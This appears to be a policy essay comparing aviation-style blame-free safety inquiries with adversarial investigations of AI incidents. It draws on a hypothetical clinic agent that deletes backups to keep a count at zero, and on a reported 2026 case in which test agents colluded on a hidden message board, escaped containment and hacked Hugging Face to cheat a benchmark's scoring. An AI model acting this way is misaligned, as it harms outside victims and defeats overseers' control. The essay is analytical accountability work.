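# Triggers and firewalls for turning an AI safety inquiry into an adversarial investigation

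## Safety inquiries and adversarial investigations

A serious accident can lead to a safety inquiry, an adversarial investigation or both. A safety inquiry looks for causes in order to prevent a recurrence, and it doesn't assign blame or liability. An adversarial investigation looks for wrongdoing and can lead to sanctions. Police, a regulator or opposing lawyers run it, and they treat what people tell them as possibly false. After air accidents, the two often run side by side. Under a staged protocol, an inquiry would begin as a safety inquiry and, if stated conditions were met, become an adversarial investigation or be replaced by one.

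In a hypothetical case, a dental clinic rents an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can run commands as well as write text) to merge duplicate patient files. Overnight, the agent deletes all the clinic's records and then the backup. A safety investigator at the AI company would probably start by asking the engineer who set the agent's permissions what she expected it to be able to do and why nothing stopped it. A detective would want to know who typed the instruction, whether anyone stood to gain from the loss, and whether anyone has accessed or changed the logs since.

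The engineer is in a difficult position because the same answer serves both the safety inquiry and the adversarial investigation. "I knew the agent could reach the backup, we all did, and we were running late" is what the safety investigator needs to hear, but it also supplies much of a negligence claim.

### How the two differ

Aviation has had international rules for safety inquiries since 1951, in an annex to the international civil aviation convention. The current edition is *Annex 13* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. Its purpose clause makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Under its definitions, a cause is an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and identifying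 one does not imply fault. A report can therefore state that a captain's late turn caused a collision without finding that the captain did wrong.

The 1951 edition had no such no-blame clause. ICAO's Council adopted it in December 1975, in an amendment that also gave certain investigation records privileged status and had the lead investigator inform aviation security authorities when necessary. Adopting these provisions together suggests that the drafters already saw them as parts of one arrangement. The rule that keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings about blame was not added until 1994. Similarly, the regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* (2025) describes the work of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties".

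A safety inquiry still has considerable power to obtain evidence. Annex 13 requires a State to give its investigators unrestricted access to the available evidence without delay. Companies that join an American investigation to provide technical help sign an NTSB form that bars them from withholding relevant information. In the table below, the safety column follows Annex 13, and the adversarial column gives the usual position in common-law countries, though the details vary considerably.

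| | Safety inquiry | Adversarial investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Powers to compel | Unrestricted access to wreckage, recordings and documents; national law settles whether a witness must answer | Warrants, subpoenas and court orders; a criminal suspect can usually stay silent |
| Treatment of witnesses | Investigators want their knowledge, and rules limit later use of their statements | Investigators test their accounts for lies, and statements can become evidence against them |
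| Standard of proof | No legal standard; investigators give causes or contributing factors where they can | Beyond reasonable doubt for a crime, usually the balance of probabilities for a civil claim |
| Publication | Public final report, if possible within twelve months | Often confidential until charges or trial; a dropped case may leave no public account |
| Outcome | Safety recommendations | Fines, prison, damages, loss of a licence, or no action |

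The row on witnesses can mislead, because safety investigators do check what people tell them. SKYbrary's *Safety Occurrence Investigation* (2025), an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, describes a phase in which investigators rebuild the sequence of events so that it agrees with the recorded data and reconciles the views of the people involved. Safety investigators and detectives interpret mismatches differently. If the engineer remembers changing the permissions on Monday and the log shows Tuesday, a safety investigator will usually assume she misremembered, and may learn something about how tired she was, while a detective has to consider that she is lying.

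The standard of proof probably matters most for anyone who wants to turn a safety inquiry into an adversarial investigation. A safety inquiry can act on a cause that is only likely, because adding an unnecessary check on deletions does little harm, but a court that convicts on the same evidence may ruin an innocent person. Annex 13's advice on final reports reflects this difference. One option it gives States is to let courts use the factual part of a report but bar the use of its analysis, conclusions and recommendations to apportion blame.

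Safety inquiries and adversarial investigations also differ over publication. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, accidents that draw heavy public attention get a written preliminary report of the established facts within thirty days. Publishing those facts helps other operators with the same fault, but a detective might well prefer to keep them from a suspect.

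### Just culture

The purpose clause governs the inquiry but not the engineer's employer, who may want to fire her. Aviation addresses this through just culture, the principle that honest errors should go unpunished. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), front-line staff should not be punished for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not protected.

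Just culture protects an engineer who gave agents write access to backups if everyone on her team did the same and nobody had trained her to do otherwise. Her protection is much less clear if she switched off a deletion warning after a colleague told her that it had already saved two customers. The exceptions in Article 16 of the regulation, which the reference page *European Union Regulations* reproduces, cover wilful misconduct and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Someone has to judge whether ignoring one warning amounts to that.

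Most cases are far from criminal, according to European just-culture guidance on SKYbrary, which puts the criminally relevant share of human actions at "only a very small proportion". This is the view of people in the field, not a count. People disagree about the less clear-cut cases. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concluded that a single European understanding of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is unrealistic, even though aviation authorities share a regulation and long practice. AI companies should expect to find the boundary no easier to agree on.

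### Candour, protection and shelter

Safety inquiries depend on candour. According to *Just Culture*, guidance from Luxembourg's aviation authority (DAC), the authorities generally learn of safety events only if the staff involved report them. Recordings are of limited help. In the clinic case, the log would show that someone widened the agent's permissions at ten past four, but probably not why they did it.

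According to a note in Annex 13, people may stop speaking openly to investigators if the information they give is used for purposes other than safety, and future investigations would suffer. It is hard to say how strong this effect is. *Criminalization of Aviation Accidents Is a Genuine Concern*, an opinion column by Stuart Lau in the aviation trade publication AIN, quotes the Flight Safety Foundation on the "chilling effect" of criminal investigations and cites a count of 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide between 1956 and 2009. That is about one prosecution a year, but the count doesn't show how often people withheld information.

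A single case can still frighten people. After a collision over the Amazon in 2006 killed 154 people, Brazil detained two American pilots for 71 days. The criminal case against them lasted 18 years, until a judge dismissed it in June 2024 because the limitation period had run out. A pilot who knows that story may well call a lawyer before talking to an investigator. This is only a plausible inference, though, and Lau gives no figure for how many reports were never made.

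Protecting what people tell a safety inquiry can also shield wrongdoing. Suppose the engineer took money to destroy the clinic's records. If nothing she tells the inquiry can ever leave it, she can confess there without her statement being used against her elsewhere. Annex 13 allows an authority designated by the State to release a protected record if the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. One factor is whether the record points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. Even Lau, who is generally wary of prosecution, accepts regulatory enforcement for wilful misconduct and, in extreme cases, prosecution.

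The opposite failure also happens, when suspicion of a crime ends the safety work. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), some States have stopped safety investigations without a final report when unlawful interference had led to the accident. In response, ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026. The new text applies from November 2028 and is meant to ensure that safety investigations are completed even when a crime is suspected. A staged protocol for AI under which the safety inquiry simply "gives way" could lose the lessons of an incident in the same way.

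### The parts of a staged protocol

A trigger is the stated condition for turning a safety inquiry into an adversarial investigation. It specifies a threshold of evidence, who decides, and the effects that follow. Annex 13 contains something close to a trigger. A lead investigator who learns of or suspects an act of unlawful interference, such as sabotage, must immediately make sure that the aviation security authorities know.

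Aviation has a low threshold for bringing in the police. ICAO's *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, a set of training slides, tells investigators that they need not be absolutely sure. Its practice procedure, written for a fictional country, gives the lead investigator at most an hour to assess the act and the chief investigator thirty minutes to decide. Once the police are involved, ICAO's guidance has the safety investigation continue in parallel with any judicial one.

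A firewall is the set of rules and separate staff that keep certain material from the safety inquiry out of the hands of adversarial investigators. Protected statements need it most. These are statements a person makes to a safety inquiry under a promise or legal rule that limits their later use against that person. The engineer's remark about the backup would be one. Even if no prosecutor may quote her remark, investigators could still make derivative use of it, which means using it as a lead to other evidence. For example, they could use it to work out which chat messages to demand, without ever mentioning it in court.

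The chat messages are part of the factual record, meaning evidence that exists independently of anyone's statement to the inquiry, such as logs, transcripts of model runs, emails, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Safety and adversarial investigators both need this evidence, and sharing it does not punish anyone for speaking to the inquiry. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what groups of AI agents do. The same record would support both a blame-free analysis of how and why an incident happened and the account courts and insurers want of who caused how much of it.

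In practice the two sorts of material arrive mixed together, for example in an interview note with log extracts pasted into it. A filter team of people outside the investigation can sort such material and pass on only what investigators may see. When several bodies investigate the same event, one of them also needs investigative priority, which is the right to lead, including first access to evidence.

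### What AI adds

An air accident investigator who suspects a deliberate act looks for a responsible person or organisation. In the clinic case, a member of the AI company's staff may have caused the deletion, the company may have knowingly sold a faulty agent, or the user at the clinic may have asked for the deletion. But the agent itself is also a suspect, because developers train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with tendencies that nobody chose.

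Suppose the log shows that the agent was given the task of bringing the number of duplicates to zero, noted that the nightly backup would restore them, and then deleted the backup. Nobody asked it to delete the backup. The agent seems to have acted towards a goal that no human gave it, which was to keep the count at zero regardless of the consequences.

A safety inquiry can treat much of this as a fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for finding the causes of agent incidents, modelled on safety-critical fields such as aviation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's three categories: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can reach, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. The same paper calls incident analysis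 in AI safety "nascent", so nobody should expect it to be as reliable as a crash investigation yet.

Deception is harder to classify under any of those headings. Sidhu and colleagues explain that SB 53, a 2025 Californian law on the most advanced models, makes it a reportable incident when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. Under this clause, there can be deception to investigate even if no person has lied. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred.

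"Evidence of intent" is an awkward trigger condition because someone has to decide whose intent counts. The law grades intent from purpose down to carelessness, but it developed those grades for people, and it is unclear which, if any, would fit an AI agent that deletes a backup to protect a count. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, made this a practical question.

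The agent's own explanation also raises problems. If an investigator asks the agent why it deleted the backup, the reply reads like a witness statement. But it is also model output, which the company can store and compare with the same model's answers when asked the question a thousand times. A promise of no punishment is meant to encourage the engineer to be candid, but it is not clear that it would make the agent's explanation any more reliable.

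## The July 2026 Hugging Face hack as a test case

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems without being asked to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym scores its exercises, so that they could cheat. They took credentials and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models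 and datasets.

Within about three months, the hack had led to a police report, a voluntary outside review, questions from a senator, subpoenas, and requests for information from the European Commission. Nobody had designed a staged protocol for such an event, so the case gives a fair idea of how cooperative and adversarial inquiries fit together without one.

### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

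A safety investigator and a detective would both start with the dates OpenAI published in a technical report on 26 August. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules of its test. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and to agents using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

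Agent traffic kept growing until the service failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it had found. On 7 July it restarted its hacking tests, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. But responders had connected the board to the tests on 27 June, so the knowledge hadn't reached the people who needed it. A safety investigator would ask how on-call staff pass on what they learn, and whether anyone had told them that agents talking to each other was a danger sign. A lawyer for an injured customer would ask who knew what on 7 July, because restarting a test despite known warnings looks much worse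 than restarting it without knowing about them. Whoever gave the advice on 27 June is in much the same position as the clinic's engineer.

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also estimates that the monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Engineers at other AI companies can use that estimate to decide what to install, but a lawyer could also use it to ask why the monitoring wasn't running in July.

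### The police report came first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents, said it could not tell which model powered them, and said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", without naming any. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had heard about the attack.

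OpenAI's chronology fits that. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to misbehaving agents in its own systems, but at first nobody connected them with Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

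Hugging Face first reported an unknown intruder to the police, and five days later the intruder turned out to be an OpenAI test. A staged protocol would have run in the opposite order. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it might not have prevented a prosecution, since in the United States prosecutors, not victims, decide whether to bring a criminal case.

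*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. The FBI does not seem to have announced since then whether it opened a case or decided against one. So when OpenAI invited outside reviewers in at the end of July, nobody outside the government could have told them whether a criminal investigation was under way. A protocol for AI incidents probably needs rules for both escalating to a criminal complaint and de-escalating from one.

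### Three reviewers and six days

OpenAI agreed the terms of an outside review on 29 July, eight days after its announcement. The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned.

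OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It picked these because, by its account, a model first gained administrator access to the internal software service on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But these dates excluded the warning in May and the days after 13 July, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent security researchers had found earlier activity against Hugging Face, which also fell outside the reviewers' dates.

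The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. They cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. This is a reasonable safety question, since METR found that the agents that started cheating had usually been given an impossible task, though a sceptic might see it as an invitation to blame the test.

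The seven questions omit more important topics, such as what OpenAI's staff knew and why the tests continued after 27 June. The parties also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The review was cooperative and assigned no blame, but it was narrower than an aviation safety inquiry, which would examine the airline as well as the aircraft.

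METR's access was also limited. Unlike air accident investigators, its team could not search for evidence themselves and had to ask OpenAI for data. They could not question the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating a model that has just hacked another company is sensible, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test how the model would behave in the same situation.

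METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It needed them because three people could not read the more than one thousand transcripts (records of what each agent did and of its written reasoning), many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and some of the agents in the attack had been running on that same model. Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the result a "slop-vestigation" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). METR warns that its AI assistants were often unreliable, and whether the agents' records can be trusted is a separate problem.

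OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used its power to limit the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result.

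The reviewers' one safeguard was a statement at the top of the report that would tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. The published statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is better than no statement, but readers have to take METR's word for what counts as important.

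How much the reviewers could find out depended heavily on when they stopped:

| Visit | Records available | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full message-board record came late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, as they did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts | A clearer outline; OpenAI later calculated that these transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity |
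| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A much revised account, based on a little over 90 per cent of message-board activity |

On 3 August METR asked for a broader set of records but said it was willing to proceed without them, provided it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed because collecting everything would have taken much longer. In its second draft, METR wrote that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked, confirmed this, and invited the team back to see a fuller set. The reviewers could not compel OpenAI to do anything. Their main leverage seems to have been the prospect of a published report with a large gap in it, which was enough in this case.

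### Why both sides wanted an early review

METR values voluntary access partly because of its timing. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so the reviewers could ask for data while staff were collecting it and talk in some depth to nine of the researchers involved, whom METR described as forthcoming. METR also called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and wants other companies to give similar access after the next incident.

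OpenAI has said less about its motives. According to its technical report, the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and OpenAI published what it had learned so that other AI companies could strengthen their containment and monitoring. It presumably also hoped to gain some credibility that a company doesn't get by investigating itself.

Speed is the best argument for what they did. The review came out 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, close to the 30 days aviation allows for a preliminary report. No regulator had published anything comparable by then. Jackson and Ford pointed out at the time that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic were due shortly, so an excellent report a year later would have been of limited use.

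METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The team knew that a report the company disliked might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR admits in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive findings.

The chilling effect that aviation investigators worry about in witnesses affected the investigators themselves in this case. Outsiders can't tell which sentences METR softened, or whether it changed more than the tone. The published findings are hardly flattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the effect on the seven answers was modest. The effect on which questions METR asked was probably larger, because a reviewer who needs an invitation is in a weak position to insist on asking what the managers knew.

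Jackson and Ford object more bluntly that the company that built the model, with its own financial and institutional interests at stake, decided who the investigators were and what they saw. They credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and call the three reviewers some of the most respected people in their field. Cotra seems to agree with much of the criticism. She wrote after publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Others have gone further and called for a federal investigator.

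### The official steps

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall was among the first officials to use legal compulsion. His office subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection laws, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

On 9 September, two weeks after the two reports appeared, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "New, disturbing evidence" had prompted the letter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hawley asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers, documents and policies by 1 October. He also called the decisions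 of OpenAI's leadership "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). In criminal law, that word describes a state of mind one step short of knowing or meaning to do harm. Its use moved the argument from what the agents had done to what the managers had risked, which no outside reviewer had looked into.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed its own incident over the summer, in which one of its Claude models got onto the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency had begun an inquiry that summer into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC had reportedly asked for documents on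 safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later in October the FTC moved from seeking documents to demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), from Axios. The agency relied on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it needed neither a special rule for AI incidents nor evidence of criminal intent.

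The European Commission moved in smaller steps, beginning with documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

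Of all the official steps, this comes closest to a staged protocol. The Commission first took what the companies chose to give it, then made formal requests, and may open proceedings that can end in a fine of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The condition for moving from the voluntary stage to the formal one was that the documents were "insufficient". But the public accounts include no test for this, so a company could not have known in advance how much it needed to disclose to stay at the voluntary stage. The condition also concerned how well the companies had cooperated, not whether there was evidence that anyone meant harm.

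The Commission may not have the power to go further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter have suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act reaches that far.

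No formal Commission case was open on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Where the rules ran out

The cooperative review and the official inquiries hardly overlapped. METR's team left OpenAI's offices on 16 August and published ten days later, and the senator's letter, the Commission's requests and the FTC's demands for testimony all came after that. The timing was lucky, because the police report was already two weeks old when the reviewers arrived, and the FBI could have come during any of the three visits.

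No published rule covered that possibility. The terms METR has described deal with scope, access, money and redaction, but they include no condition for stopping the review and name no one who could stop it. In practice, it ended once the records were nearly complete and OpenAI had sent its last edits. If investigators had arrived with a warrant on 5 August, OpenAI's lawyers would quite likely have told staff to stop talking, and the public might have been left with a draft based on less than a third of the agents' activity.

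The reviewers also had no rule for what to do if they found evidence of a crime. METR's published terms contain no duty like the one in Annex 13 to alert the security authorities. If a transcript had shown an employee deliberately helping the agents escape, OpenAI could have struck the passage about it from the report as non-public information, and METR could have told readers only that something important was missing.

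The nine researchers who talked to METR had no published protection either. A private confidentiality agreement does not usually stop an American agency from demanding documents, so the FTC could probably ask METR for its interview notes and successive drafts, then compare the drafts with the public version to see what OpenAI had wanted removed. There is no sign that it has done so. But nobody could honestly promise researchers that such interviews would stay confidential, and those who read about the October demands for testimony may be less forthcoming in the next cooperative inquiry.

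The nearest thing to a firewall in this case was OpenAI's use of outside lawyers, who had help from technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike. American companies often hire experts through their lawyers because legal privilege may then let them withhold the experts' work from an opponent. OpenAI has not said that this was its reason. If the privilege holds, though, regulators and other AI companies may be unable to read the most candid account of what went wrong unless OpenAI chooses to release it.

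Even Hugging Face, the victim, had to ask OpenAI for evidence as a favour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that on 25 July Delangue said he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He wanted the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their activity. OpenAI offered a technical report but had not publicly agreed to his other requests, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the published report contained no code and left out the wording of OpenAI's instructions to the agents.

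OpenAI plans to introduce what it calls "escalation triggers". Signs of misbehaviour by a model, such as an attempt to get past a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, would trigger a response that depends on their severity. The plan will also specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, and who tells the organisations affected. These rules are for containing a model, and the decisions OpenAI lists do not include when to call in outside investigators or what to give them.

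## Whether an AI inquiry should start without blame

Before the July hack, nobody had settled whether an AI incident calls for a blame-free inquiry, a search for wrongdoing or some mixture. There are four basic arrangements. An inquiry can start as a safety inquiry and become adversarial when a trigger is met. A safety inquiry and an adversarial investigation can run separately from the first day. Investigators can look for wrongdoing from the start. Finally, a safety inquiry can run to its end whatever it finds, leaving others to discover any wrongdoing.

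### Four ways to begin

The case for turning an inquiry adversarial only after a trigger depends on few incidents being crimes. If nearly all are mistakes, sending detectives in the first week frightens many honest witnesses to catch very few culprits. In the clinic case, the engineer could explain the agent's permissions on the first day, and the police would come only if, say, a payment from one of the clinic's rivals turned up. A staged protocol also requires fewer experts, because it needs only one team at a time, and few people can make sense of a thousand agent transcripts.

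If engineers know that a blame-free inquiry may turn into an adversarial investigation, they have reason to be guarded from the start, unless a firewall protects what they say before the switch. Starting without blame also gives a guilty employee some time to hide or destroy evidence.

Two separate inquiries avoid the first problem, because the promise to the engineer does not depend on what investigators find later. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND give some support to this arrangement in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found that systems rarely aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, people will soon stop making voluntary confessions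 to a regulator that fines them for what they confess. They conclude that a government wanting both may need several systems with one goal each. They were writing about how news of an incident reaches officials, but the same conflict arises once an inquiry begins.

Separating the teams also has drawbacks. Both will want the same logs and the same engineer, and her lawyer will prepare her for the riskier interview. A company could also exploit the separation by telling each team that it has already given everything to the other.

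Starting with an adversarial investigation makes most sense if the company is the main obstacle to finding out what happened. METR's reviewers could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, whereas an investigator with a subpoena can demand evidence without the company's consent. Staff at an AI company may also have less reason than a pilot to want the fault found, because a pilot is on board the aircraft, while they may bear very little of the harm their agents do to strangers.

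Several groups asked for something like this after the hack. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation and binding federal standards. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of limiting independent accountability. It demanded a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents posted on public websites over several weeks. It also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. These are good questions, and most of them fell outside the agreed scope of the METR review. But a company facing such a letter will answer through its lawyers, who are unlikely to volunteer anything.

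Investigators can make the simplest promise if a safety inquiry never becomes adversarial. METR's 28 July call for independent root-cause investigations fits this approach best. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have outside researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would try to find out what "motives" drove an agent and whether particular training runs had reinforced them. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

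The proposed investigation is technical, and much of it can be done without identifying a suspect. The researchers would rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier examples and interview staff. In the most thorough version, developers would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. The proposal, as The Decoder describes it, includes no protection for staff who give interviews and no rule for handling evidence of a crime.

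### What the proposals leave out

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI set out the most developed proposal for a public body in The Guardian in September. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony and the staff to examine the AI systems involved. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. They complain that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July hack.

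Arnold and Llerena ask for "clear triggers" for opening an investigation, but the quoted proposal doesn't cover a later switch to an adversarial one. They would give legal protection to "certain confidential information", probably meaning trade secrets more than an engineer's admissions, since they offer this as a way to protect developers' legitimate interests. They would also let one agency take priority so that investigations don't duplicate each other. In the quoted passages, they don't mention whether the new body would have a rule like the NTSB's for handing over the lead when a crash looks deliberate.

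It is also unclear how free of blame their body would be, because they want it to examine OpenAI's conduct as well as the technical facts. The NTSB examines airlines' conduct without assigning liability, so their body could do the same, but a company that has just received a subpoena may still think it is being blamed.

Other proposals each supply one part of such a system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents and make safety recommendations. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation of the hack, with help from outside auditors. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill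 would create cyber and AI review board* that in November members of Congress from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

None of these proposals specifies a full staged protocol, with a threshold for switching, a person who decides and a rule for what happens to earlier statements. Researchers don't seem to have treated this as a gap either. The 2026 survey by Sidhu and colleagues lists open problems in defining, classifying, monitoring, reporting and analysing AI incidents. It discusses what purposes incident reports should serve, but doesn't list the question of how a safety inquiry should become an adversarial investigation.

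### Whether protection makes people talk

The argument for starting without blame has four premises: people who know what went wrong will speak only if someone protects them, investigators can't get this knowledge elsewhere, the knowledge prevents harm, and this benefit justifies the loss of accountability.

The best-known figures for the first premise come from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law granting controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they promptly reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

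Protection probably contributed to a jump that large. But the same law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise was due to protection and how much to the threat of punishment. The count would also have risen if controllers had started reporting trivial slips but no more of the serious ones.

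Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected those reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and saying they would be more likely to report with protection doesn't mean they would never report without it.

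Two American reporting schemes show that success depends on much more than removing blame. Pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The railway regulator later set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work.

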